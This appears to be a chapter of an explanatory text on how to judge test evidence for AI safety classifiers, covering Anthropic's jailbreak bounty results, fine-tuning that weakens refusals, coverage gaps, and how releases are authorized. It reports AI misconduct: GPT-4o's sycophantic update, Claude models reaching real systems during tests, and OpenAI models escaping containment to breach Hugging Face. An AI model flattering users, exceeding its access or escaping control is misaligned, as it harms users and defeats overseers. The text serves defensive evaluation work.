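If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To have even odds of a billion more, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without a failure. An observer who starts with an opinion can be more confident after the same test, but most of the final confidence then comes from that opinion. In one example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must more or less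 believe before the test that the system will run that long without failing.

Testing a system and repairing its faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

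A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next safeguard will work. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the chat company's last four classifiers all worked, that is five in six. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and the researchers know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

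Neither paper offers a way to demonstrate such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a target they can measure or give up trying to measure reliability by experiment, and they like neither choice. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good development process combined with a long test without failures supports a stronger claim than either does alone, but still not a strong enough one. They recommend simple designs and small changes to systems that have already proved reliable. In the related paper *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler propose that engineers design critical systems so that people can analyze them, for instance by limiting how many interacting components any one reliability calculation includes.

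Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about systems that engineers understand well. They recommend showing only what is needed for the next stage of use. If engineers have strong confidence in a system before testing, a test without failures can support a claim about ten times as many hours of operation, so 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to cover the few copies in use in the first year. That year's experience then helps support a claim about the second year, when more copies are in use. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this exposes the first users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think this is acceptable if the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

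The chat company can't easily follow this advice. Its engineers can't get that prior confidence by analyzing a trained classifier. The method also assumes that future use will be like past use, and a new attack can suddenly make that assumption false.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly tested a safeguard much like the one in the example. Its engineers write a "constitution," a plain-English list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. They use a language model to turn the list into training examples, then train classifiers on those examples to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

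*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that outside testers attacked. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. It asked them to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. There were ten questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total.

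None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs detailed, reliable answers at almost every step of making a weapon. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they have a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten. This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but it applies less to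 someone who already knows nine of the steps and needs only one more answer. The paper also reports the partial results, so readers who prefer Willison's standard can apply it.

The exercise also revealed problems outside the classifiers. One report appeared to succeed completely because a programming error let the service keep sending text briefly after a classifier had flagged it. Many of the best-scoring reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think those answers would have been much less useful than the scores imply.

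The researchers later sent a sample of the testers' prompts to versions of the system with parts removed. Ordinary Claude, with no classifiers, gave a harmful answer to about 14 percent of them. With both classifiers on, the figure was 0.5 percent. So about 86 percent of these prompts would have failed even without the classifiers.

For the next round, the team built a version practical enough to use. They added many more examples of harmless content, based the classifiers on a smaller model, and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. They tested it with computer-generated attacks, after removing any that failed even against a model with no safety training. There were 10,000 of these prompts, according to Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of these, 86 percent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 percent against Claude with the classifiers. This was a more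 severe test per prompt, since thousands of the attacks would have succeeded without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The automated tests had not shown how long the system would last against people who could learn from failed attempts.

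Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged, whereas in normal operation it could repair a weakness or investigate suspicious users. This made the result easier to interpret, because participants spent all 3,700 hours on the same classifiers. The grader was imperfect, and Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions.

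The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), describes a test in which testers attacked the first generation again, along with three new designs. The first generation judged requests and replies separately, while the new designs use a classifier that reads each reply together with its request. To reduce computation, the later designs run a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the lightweight check reads signals from inside Claude. A finding is "high-risk" if, on more than five of eight questions, the attack got at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

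| Design | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

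The reduction in computing is large and easy to measure. The gain in protection is less certain, because the final version's rate of high-risk findings is based on a single finding. If the final version were as weak as the first generation, testers would expect between three and four high-risk findings in 198,000 attempts, but they would get one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage design, they would get one or none about half the time. Both percentages treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. The result makes it likely that the final version is better than the first generation, but it is little help in judging whether it is better than the two-stage design.

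The comparison of refusal rates needs similar care. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested the first-generation system alongside the new ones, its refusal rate was only 0.073 percent. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. The final version also has a slightly higher refusal rate than the two designs before it.

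### Why a passed test may not predict use

In the paid program, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Many failed attempts therefore don't show that more skilled testers would fail too. A reader should ask who the testers were, how long they had, what tools they used, and whether they had beaten similar safeguards before. If they had never broken a safeguard, their failure to break this one is weak evidence that it works.

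Payment affects how hard testers try and when they stop. The first program paid testers once an answer had half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

The test requests may also differ from the ones the service will receive. In the 2025 program, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions like the easiest one, the same classifiers would have looked much worse. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, and note that their results concern a chatbot with preset questions. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its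 reliability for one user from its reliability for another.

Bloomfield and Rushby list what engineers need before they can draw statistical conclusions from a test, even for a modest failure rate such as 1 in 1,000. The engineers must know how people will use the system, sample at random from that use, reproduce the system's real operating environment, and recognize failures reliably. The chat company can sample harmless messages from its own traffic. It has no comparable supply of messages from people trying to build a weapon, so its testers have to invent them.

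Testers with a stake in the result may choose easier requests or interpret borderline answers generously, even without meaning to. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, safety-critical industries require more separation between a system's builders and the people who check it when the danger is greater. They regard red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as a weak form of assurance for AI even when outsiders do it.

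Anthropic's tests were partly independent. Outside testers earned money by breaking the system, so their interests opposed the company's, and government institutes in Britain and the United States attacked some versions. But Anthropic chose the questions, built the grader, and decided which of the four winning attacks in the public challenge was universal. It did publish results that embarrassed it, which is some evidence of good faith. It would be better for the chat company to have an outside group choose the requests and judge the answers, with freedom to publish whatever it finds and the same fee whether the classifier passes or fails.

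A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Their score is the chance that, given a random test and a random real conversation, a model rates the test as more test-like, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. The experiment measured only recognition, and a model that recognizes a test may still behave as usual. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model by now, and there is no reason to assume that newer ones are worse at recognizing tests.

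For the chat service, the danger comes mainly from the large chat model. If the model refuses a request because it looks like a test, the testers may wrongly credit the classifier with the refusal, and the model may answer a similar request from a real user. The testers can reduce this problem by scoring the classifier separately, on dangerous replies from a model with no safety training, and by writing requests that look like ordinary conversations.

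Another option is to run the classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their final version for a month. Those conversations came from ordinary use, so nothing about them could look like a test. This method is good for counting harmless messages that the classifier would have refused, but poor for counting missed attacks, because the attacks aren't labeled and the company would have to find the misses another way.

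## Checking that the evidence is about the system in use

By June the chat company has installed a new version of its model, turned on web search and opened the service to businesses. Its safety page still gives the result of the March test, in which the model answered 30 of 1,000 weapons requests. That figure is accurate for the system tested in March, but nobody has tested the service that people now use.

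Anyone who wants to apply a test result to another configuration needs a reason to think the differences don't matter. Sometimes that reason is easy to find. If the company has changed only the color of the "send" button, for example, the March result still holds.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to tie each test result to what was tested. Every safety claim becomes a record with six parts: a name for the property, a plain description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The context lists the test conditions. In one example, an image classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 under a standard attack, and the context gives the model type, the image set and the software version.

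With such records, the chat company could compare the hash from March with the hash of the model now running and see that they differ. It would still have to work out whether the difference matters. The context also contains only what somebody thought to write down, so whoever writes the record needs a list of what to include.

### What to compare

The differences in this table would void the March result as evidence that the classifier works, but they would not show that the classifier has failed.

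| Item | A difference that would void the result |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The company has retrained the chat model or the classifier, even on harmless material |
| System prompt | New instructions tell the model that its users are professional biologists |
| Tools | Users can now upload photographs, or the model can search the web |
| Safeguards and settings | The classifier is off for business accounts, or its threshold has gone from 0.8 to 0.9 |
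| Users | The testers were amateurs writing in English, and the service now has expert users or users writing in Portuguese |
| Surroundings | The testers used a quiet server, and the public service sends replies unscored when it is busy |
| Capability of the model | The new chat model knows much more biology, or is better at getting around restrictions, than the one in the test |

Some differences invalidate only part of a result. If the company lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the classifier will withhold every reply it withheld before and perhaps some more. The March figure for missed requests is still a fair upper limit, but the figure for harmless messages refused may now be too low.

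The last item is easy to forget because the model is what the safeguard protects people from. A classifier that misses 1 in 100 requests may be adequate for a model that knows little about pathogens but inadequate for one that knows a lot. The relevant capability can also rise without any change to the weights, as users learn to get more out of the model.

A product's name doesn't reliably identify its weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all under the same name. A reader who sees a test of "GPT-4o" therefore needs a date or version number to know which version was tested.

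The reader should also compare the systems as they ran, not as they were planned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection available. Someone who filled in the checklist from the test plan would have written "no internet access" and could have found the error only by trying the connection.

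### Coverage

Coverage is the share of actual use in which a safeguard is running. Suppose the chat company's classifier stops 99 percent of the harmful requests it checks but runs on only 90 percent of traffic, because the company left it off for business accounts. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the classifier checks 900 out of every 1,000 and misses 9. The other 100 never reach it, so 109 get through. That is 10.9 percent, almost eleven times the 1 percent a reader would expect from the test.

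If the classifier checks a fraction *c* of use and stops a fraction *d* of what it checks, the fraction that gets through is 1 − *cd*.

| Stopped where the classifier runs | Coverage | Harmful requests that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 109 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 101 |
| 100% | 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 99% | 20 |

Even if the engineers spent a year making the classifier perfect, the total would fall only from 109 to 100. Switching the classifier on for most of the business accounts would reduce the total to 20.

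Attackers are unlikely to spread their requests evenly across account types. If half of the harmful requests come through business accounts because people have learned that those accounts aren't checked, about 505 out of 1,000 get through. A small gap in coverage is tolerable only if nobody can find it or choose to use it.

This check also applies to a company's own use of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test escaped their contained environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, it had tested and validated the containment, but the safeguards it uses for its public products were not running in that environment.

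The containment failure shows that a test result can become outdated when the models change, even if nobody has altered the barrier. A test shows that a barrier held against whatever the testers used on it. If later models are more skilled or more persistent, the old result is little evidence that the barrier will hold against them.

The other safeguards did not cover this test. OpenAI had left them off to measure what the models could do, which was reasonable but made safety depend more on the containment. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight,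 so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

When a stronger model makes an earlier test of a barrier out of date, a company repeats the test with that model, under additional protection. To find where safeguards are missing, it lists every place its models run and checks which safeguards are on in each.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European Space Agency (ESA) first launched its Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

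The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, to measure which way it was pointing and how it was moving. Their design, including the software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of the software aligned each unit's sensors before launch, and its results were meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which would take 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

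Early in its flight, Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4. The alignment software calculated a number related to that speed, and an error occurred when it tried to store the number in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, because the engineers had in mind random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit sent diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go. In terms of the beta-factor model, every failure of this kind had a shared cause, so the second unit added no protection against them.

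The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three alone to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a wide margin of safety, but they seem not to have checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the unit could meet its specification and still be wrong for the rocket, which is the gap between verification and validation.

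The tests had the same gap, because engineers rigorously tested the unit for environmental conditions such as those of a launch but never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. They could have revealed the fault on the ground by feeding a real unit the signals of a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

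The inquiry board attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, disagreed. He argued in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the only cause was a fault in system engineering, the work of fitting parts together into a whole. This seems the better description, since the software had worked well on one rocket and failed when engineers moved it to another. Under either explanation, the engineers needed the same test, which they had not run.

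Ariane 4's record was good evidence about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. On the checklist, the software and its settings would have matched, but the surroundings would not. The engineers could have compared the two trajectories before launch. ESA's corrective measures included switching off the alignment software after liftoff, simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics, and using real equipment in system tests wherever possible.

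### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI company can run into the same problem by changing only the model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

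OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which checks the company had made:

| Check | What it measured | What it showed about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch it |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Little, because the users at risk were not malicious |
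| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers said that it felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |

None of the tests that a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A reader who looked for evidence for each statement in the Model Spec would have found none for the statement on sycophancy.

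OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, and it thinks this probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It then used the same kind of ratings to judge the update in an A/B test. A model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well on such a test, so good ratings had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence against sycophancy. The ratio may have been less than 1, in which case good ratings should have made OpenAI more worried.

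OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. The rules for combining results in Zhao's system also need care. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer. Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score as a cautious estimate. But if the vote succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the true figure could be as low as 0.4, and only testing the two models together would show what it is.

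Before the launch, OpenAI had good scores, but a few testers were uneasy. It relied on the scores and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight, since some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and a company can't cancel a release over every vague complaint. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and used them to write a new test.

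Public use revealed the problem within about two days. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. Its experience with that version then applied to the system in use again. The chat company can't count on its users to reveal a failure this way, because millions of people notice when a chatbot starts to flatter them, but a person who gets help with a weapon will not complain.

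### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Companies can adapt a general model to a particular task, such as customer service, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Researchers have found that fine-tuning often weakens the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, even when the examples are harmless. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the share of harmful requests that succeed typically rises sharply, and in some earlier experiments it peaked after as few as 100 examples.

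*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes experiments on two small models with public weights, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of math word problems unrelated to safety, made both substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful material. The researchers' own fine-tuning method preserved much more of the models' safety, but an outside group would need to confirm that.

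They had used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. If a company keeps those numbers in a separate file, the hash of the original weights will still match the one from the safety test, even though the model now behaves differently. The record therefore has to include every file that affects the model's behavior.

Researchers disagree about why harmless training has this effect. They have attributed it to a few unusual examples, aggressive training settings, and the way small changes to the weights affect behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that the training disrupts a mechanism that steers dangerous requests toward a refusal. Until they know which explanation is right, engineers can't reliably predict which fine-tuning is safe, so they have to test the result. The size of the effect may also differ in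 the largest commercial models, so the findings are a reason to retest those models but can't be used to estimate how much worse they will be.

Suppose the chat company fine-tunes its chat model on polite conversations with customers. With the classifier off, the model now answers 900 of the 1,000 test requests, up from 600. If the classifier still stops 95 percent of the answers, the service gives 45, which is 50 percent more than the company's figure of 30, even though nobody has changed the classifier.

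### Why evidence ages

A safeguard can also fail without anyone deliberately changing anything. A sprinkler valve may rust shut, and because it is rarely used, nobody finds out until there is a test or a fire. Engineers have a simple formula for protective devices like this.

Let λ be the average number of hidden failures per year, and let *T* be the number of years between tests. Assume that each test finds any failure and that someone repairs it immediately. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has failed is about λ*t*, as long as this number is small. It rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so its average is half of that:

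average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If a valve has 0.02 hidden failures a year and is tested every year, it will fail in about 1 percent of emergencies. If it is tested every ten years, it will fail in 9.4 percent. The valve is the same in both cases, but there is less reason to trust it on the ten-year schedule because the evidence is on average ten times as old.

Some failures of the classifier fit this formula well. For example, a programmer might rename a field in the software, so that every message reaches the classifier empty and gets a score of zero. Weapons requests are rare, so nobody would notice. If such a failure happens once every two years, monthly tests would leave the classifier disconnected about 2 percent of the time on average. A program that sends one obviously dangerous request every day and checks that the service withholds the reply would reduce that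 share to about 0.07 percent, at almost no cost.

The analogy does not hold for other failures. Valves rust at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can estimate λ from the records of thousands of similar valves. A classifier is more likely to fail when it is updated or when someone invents a new attack, and engineers have no long record of similar classifiers from which to estimate how often that will happen.

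The formula also assumes that emergencies come at random. A fire is no more likely to start when the valve has rusted, but attackers who learn that the classifier has a weakness come back and tell others. If the classifier is vulnerable for 1 percent of the year, far more than 1 percent of the year's weapons requests may arrive in that time.

Repeating an old test may not find a new failure. Engineers have a version of the formula for tests that find only some faults. If the yearly test of the valve finds half of its possible failures, and the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the valve after ten years, the average probability of failure is 0.5 × 1 percent plus 0.5 × 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. Similarly, if the chat company sent the same 1,000 requests every month, it would learn whether the classifier still stops those requests, but not whether it stops an attack that somebody invented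 in May. To find that out, it would need new requests from people who follow what attackers are doing.

### When to test again

In its launch document, the chat company promised to retest the classifier "after every major update." This leaves it free to decide afterward that an update was minor. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and concluded from the result that there is no such thing as a small launch. It is better to agree on a list of events in advance, with the test that each one requires:

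| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any change to the software, the system prompt or the settings | The automatic test with the existing requests |
| New weights for the chat model or the classifier, including fine-tuning | The automatic test, then new attacks by skilled people |
| A new tool or type of input | Attacks that use it |
| A new group of users, or a new language | Requests like the ones those users could send |
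| News of an attack that works on a similar classifier | The same attack and variations on it |
| An incident, or a warning that nobody can explain | An investigation, then the tests that it suggests |
| Evidence that the chat model is more capable than the company thought | The full test, against a stricter standard |
| Six months without any of these | The full test with new requests |

The six months are illustrative. A company that updates its model every week can't have people attack each version for a month. It can release fewer versions, or limit each update to changes that the automatic tests cover well. Otherwise it should treat the new version as untested. In Zhao's system, a program would enforce part of this by blocking any release whose record does not satisfy a set of written rules. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype and a system that answers questions from stored documents.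 Such a program helps when people forget a check, but it enforces only the rules that someone has chosen and written down.

Existing commitments to reassess vary in strength. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle," including after release, and that it can draw on monitoring and on investigations of serious incidents. Because of the word "may," this commits OpenAI to little. OpenAI also records conditions under which its justification for a release could fail. These are more useful because they could serve as a list of events like the one above. The value of such a list depends on how specific it is, since "a significant change in capability" would leave as much room for argument as "major update."

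Older industries have stricter rules. Part 52, for example, requires a new demonstration that a completed test entry holds when new information undermines it. After the loss of Ariane 5, the inquiry board called for complete simulations before any mission, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*. An AI company that copied this rule would have to automate most of the work, because a chat service may change several times a week, while a rocket flies a few times a year.

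Someone also has to act when one of these events occurs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had noticed models getting around their restrictions about a month before a security tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and the breach followed in July. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who must respond to such warnings. For each event in its table, the chat company could list who must act and what happens until the new test is finished. The entry for web search might be "The feature stays off until the head of testing has seen the results."

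## Deciding whether to permit operation

Suppose the chat company has retested the June version of its service. An outside team sent 300 difficult weapons requests and got no detailed answers. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of such requests that succeed. The head of deployment needs more than this number to decide who may use the service.

She is considering two releases. In one, the company opens the service to the public and expects 100 serious attempts a year to get help with weapons. In the other, it admits only 40 researchers whose identities and employers it has checked, and expects five such attempts a year. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

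| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

With the 1 percent bound from the test, the chance of at least one success in a year is up to 63 percent for the public release and up to about 5 percent for the release to researchers. The test may therefore be good enough for the release to researchers but not for the public release.

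The forecasts of 100 attempts and five attempts matter as much as the success rate, but they did not come from the test. The company might base them on its records of suspicious accounts, and could easily be wrong. The attempts also may not be independent, because attackers who find a working method can share it.

The head of deployment also has to decide how much risk is worth taking. Suppose she thinks one detailed answer would be ten times as bad as a year without the service. If she cautiously treats the upper bound as the chance of such an answer, she should permit a release only when it is below 10 percent. She can then admit the researchers but not the public. A colleague who accepts every number in the test report but thinks a detailed answer would be 100 times as bad as a year without the service would set the limit at 1 percent and refuse both.

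### What an authorization should contain

An approval that consists of the words "launch approved" leaves staff to guess what they may launch, and for whom. A more useful one has eight parts. For the researchers, the head of deployment might write:

| Part | Entry for the chat service |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The June chat model and classifier, identified by their hashes, with web search off and the threshold at 0.8 |
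| Permitted uses | Research questions from 40 named people at approved laboratories |
| Evidence relied on | The outside team's test of this configuration: 300 difficult requests, no detailed answers |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to a 5 percent chance a year of at least one detailed answer, assuming five serious attempts |
| Person answerable | The head of deployment, by name |
| Conditions | The classifier runs on every account, and staff read each flagged exchange within a day |
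| Expiry | Six months after signing |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any detailed answer to a weapons request, or a published attack that works on this type of classifier |

Conditions are things the company must keep doing, while grounds for withdrawal are events that end the permission. If nobody agrees on those events in advance, staff will have to argue about them during an incident, when closing the service is most expensive. Writing down the residual risk also makes it harder to claim later that the company thought there was none.

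The United States government uses a procedure like this for its own computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, describes it in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). An agency categorizes a system by how much harm a security failure would do, then selects and implements security and privacy safeguards, called controls. Assessors check whether the controls work as intended and report any weaknesses they find, but they do not decide whether those weaknesses are acceptable to the agency.

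The authorizing official, a senior person who answers for the risk, decides whether a system may operate. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk. The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a plan with dates for fixing known weaknesses. The official can therefore permit a system with known faults, but may also refuse or attach conditions and an end date. Some agencies replace the end date with continuous monitoring, and certain events then trigger a new review. A new authorizing official must review the documents and sign a new decision before taking on the risk.

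NIST wrote the framework for controls that an assessor can often check by inspecting a setting, such as whether employees need a second password. An assessor of the classifier would have less evidence to rely on. But the chat company could keep the people who report the classifier's weaknesses separate from the person who decides whether to accept them.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on where the evidence ends

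NIST's procedure works well if assessors can finish their work without judging how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether anyone can do that.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. On this view, an evaluator who writes "the classifier is effective" has already judged how bad a mistake would be.

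Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people act on it. He noted that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and that being wrong does more harm in some than in others. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough, given the evidence, to use on animals but not on children, so no single standard for accepting "this batch contains no live virus" would suit both. The chat company's two releases also need different standards, so testers who announced only that the classifier had "passed" would be choosing a standard that suits at most one of them.

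Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 99 percent confident without accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. This answer works better for private beliefs than for published test reports, because the writer of a report has to decide when to stop checking the number.

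Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found value judgments much earlier in the research. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors because some slides were borderline. Calling borderline slides cancerous raises more false alarms, while calling them harmless misses more cancers. Choosing between these errors involves judging which is worse, and that judgment has already affected the data by the time someone calculates a probability from them.

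The testers who grade the chat service's replies face the same choice. Suppose that four of the 300 replies had about half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. If the testers don't count these as successes, they report no successes and an upper bound of 1 percent. If they do, the upper bound is about 3 percent, and the chance of at least one success in the public release rises from 63 to 95 percent. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its prototype, the best attacks also looked weaker when the researchers counted only fully detailed answers.

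If Jeffrey is right, evaluators should give executives success rates and their uncertainty, and avoid words like "safe" and "sufficient." The executives should then explain how much risk they accepted and why. If Rudner and Douglas are right, executives who receive only a final rate are also relying on the graders' opinions about which mistakes matter most. The executives should help choose the grading standard before the test, preferably with some of the people who would bear the risk. The evaluators would share responsibility for the result.

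Evaluators can largely satisfy both sides by reporting the result under a strict standard and a lenient one. They cannot do this for every small choice in a test, so Douglas seems right that the separation can never be complete. But this does not give evaluators the authority to release a product. They may know better than anyone how often the classifier fails and still have no special insight into how much risk other people should bear.

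### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI also separates advice from decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

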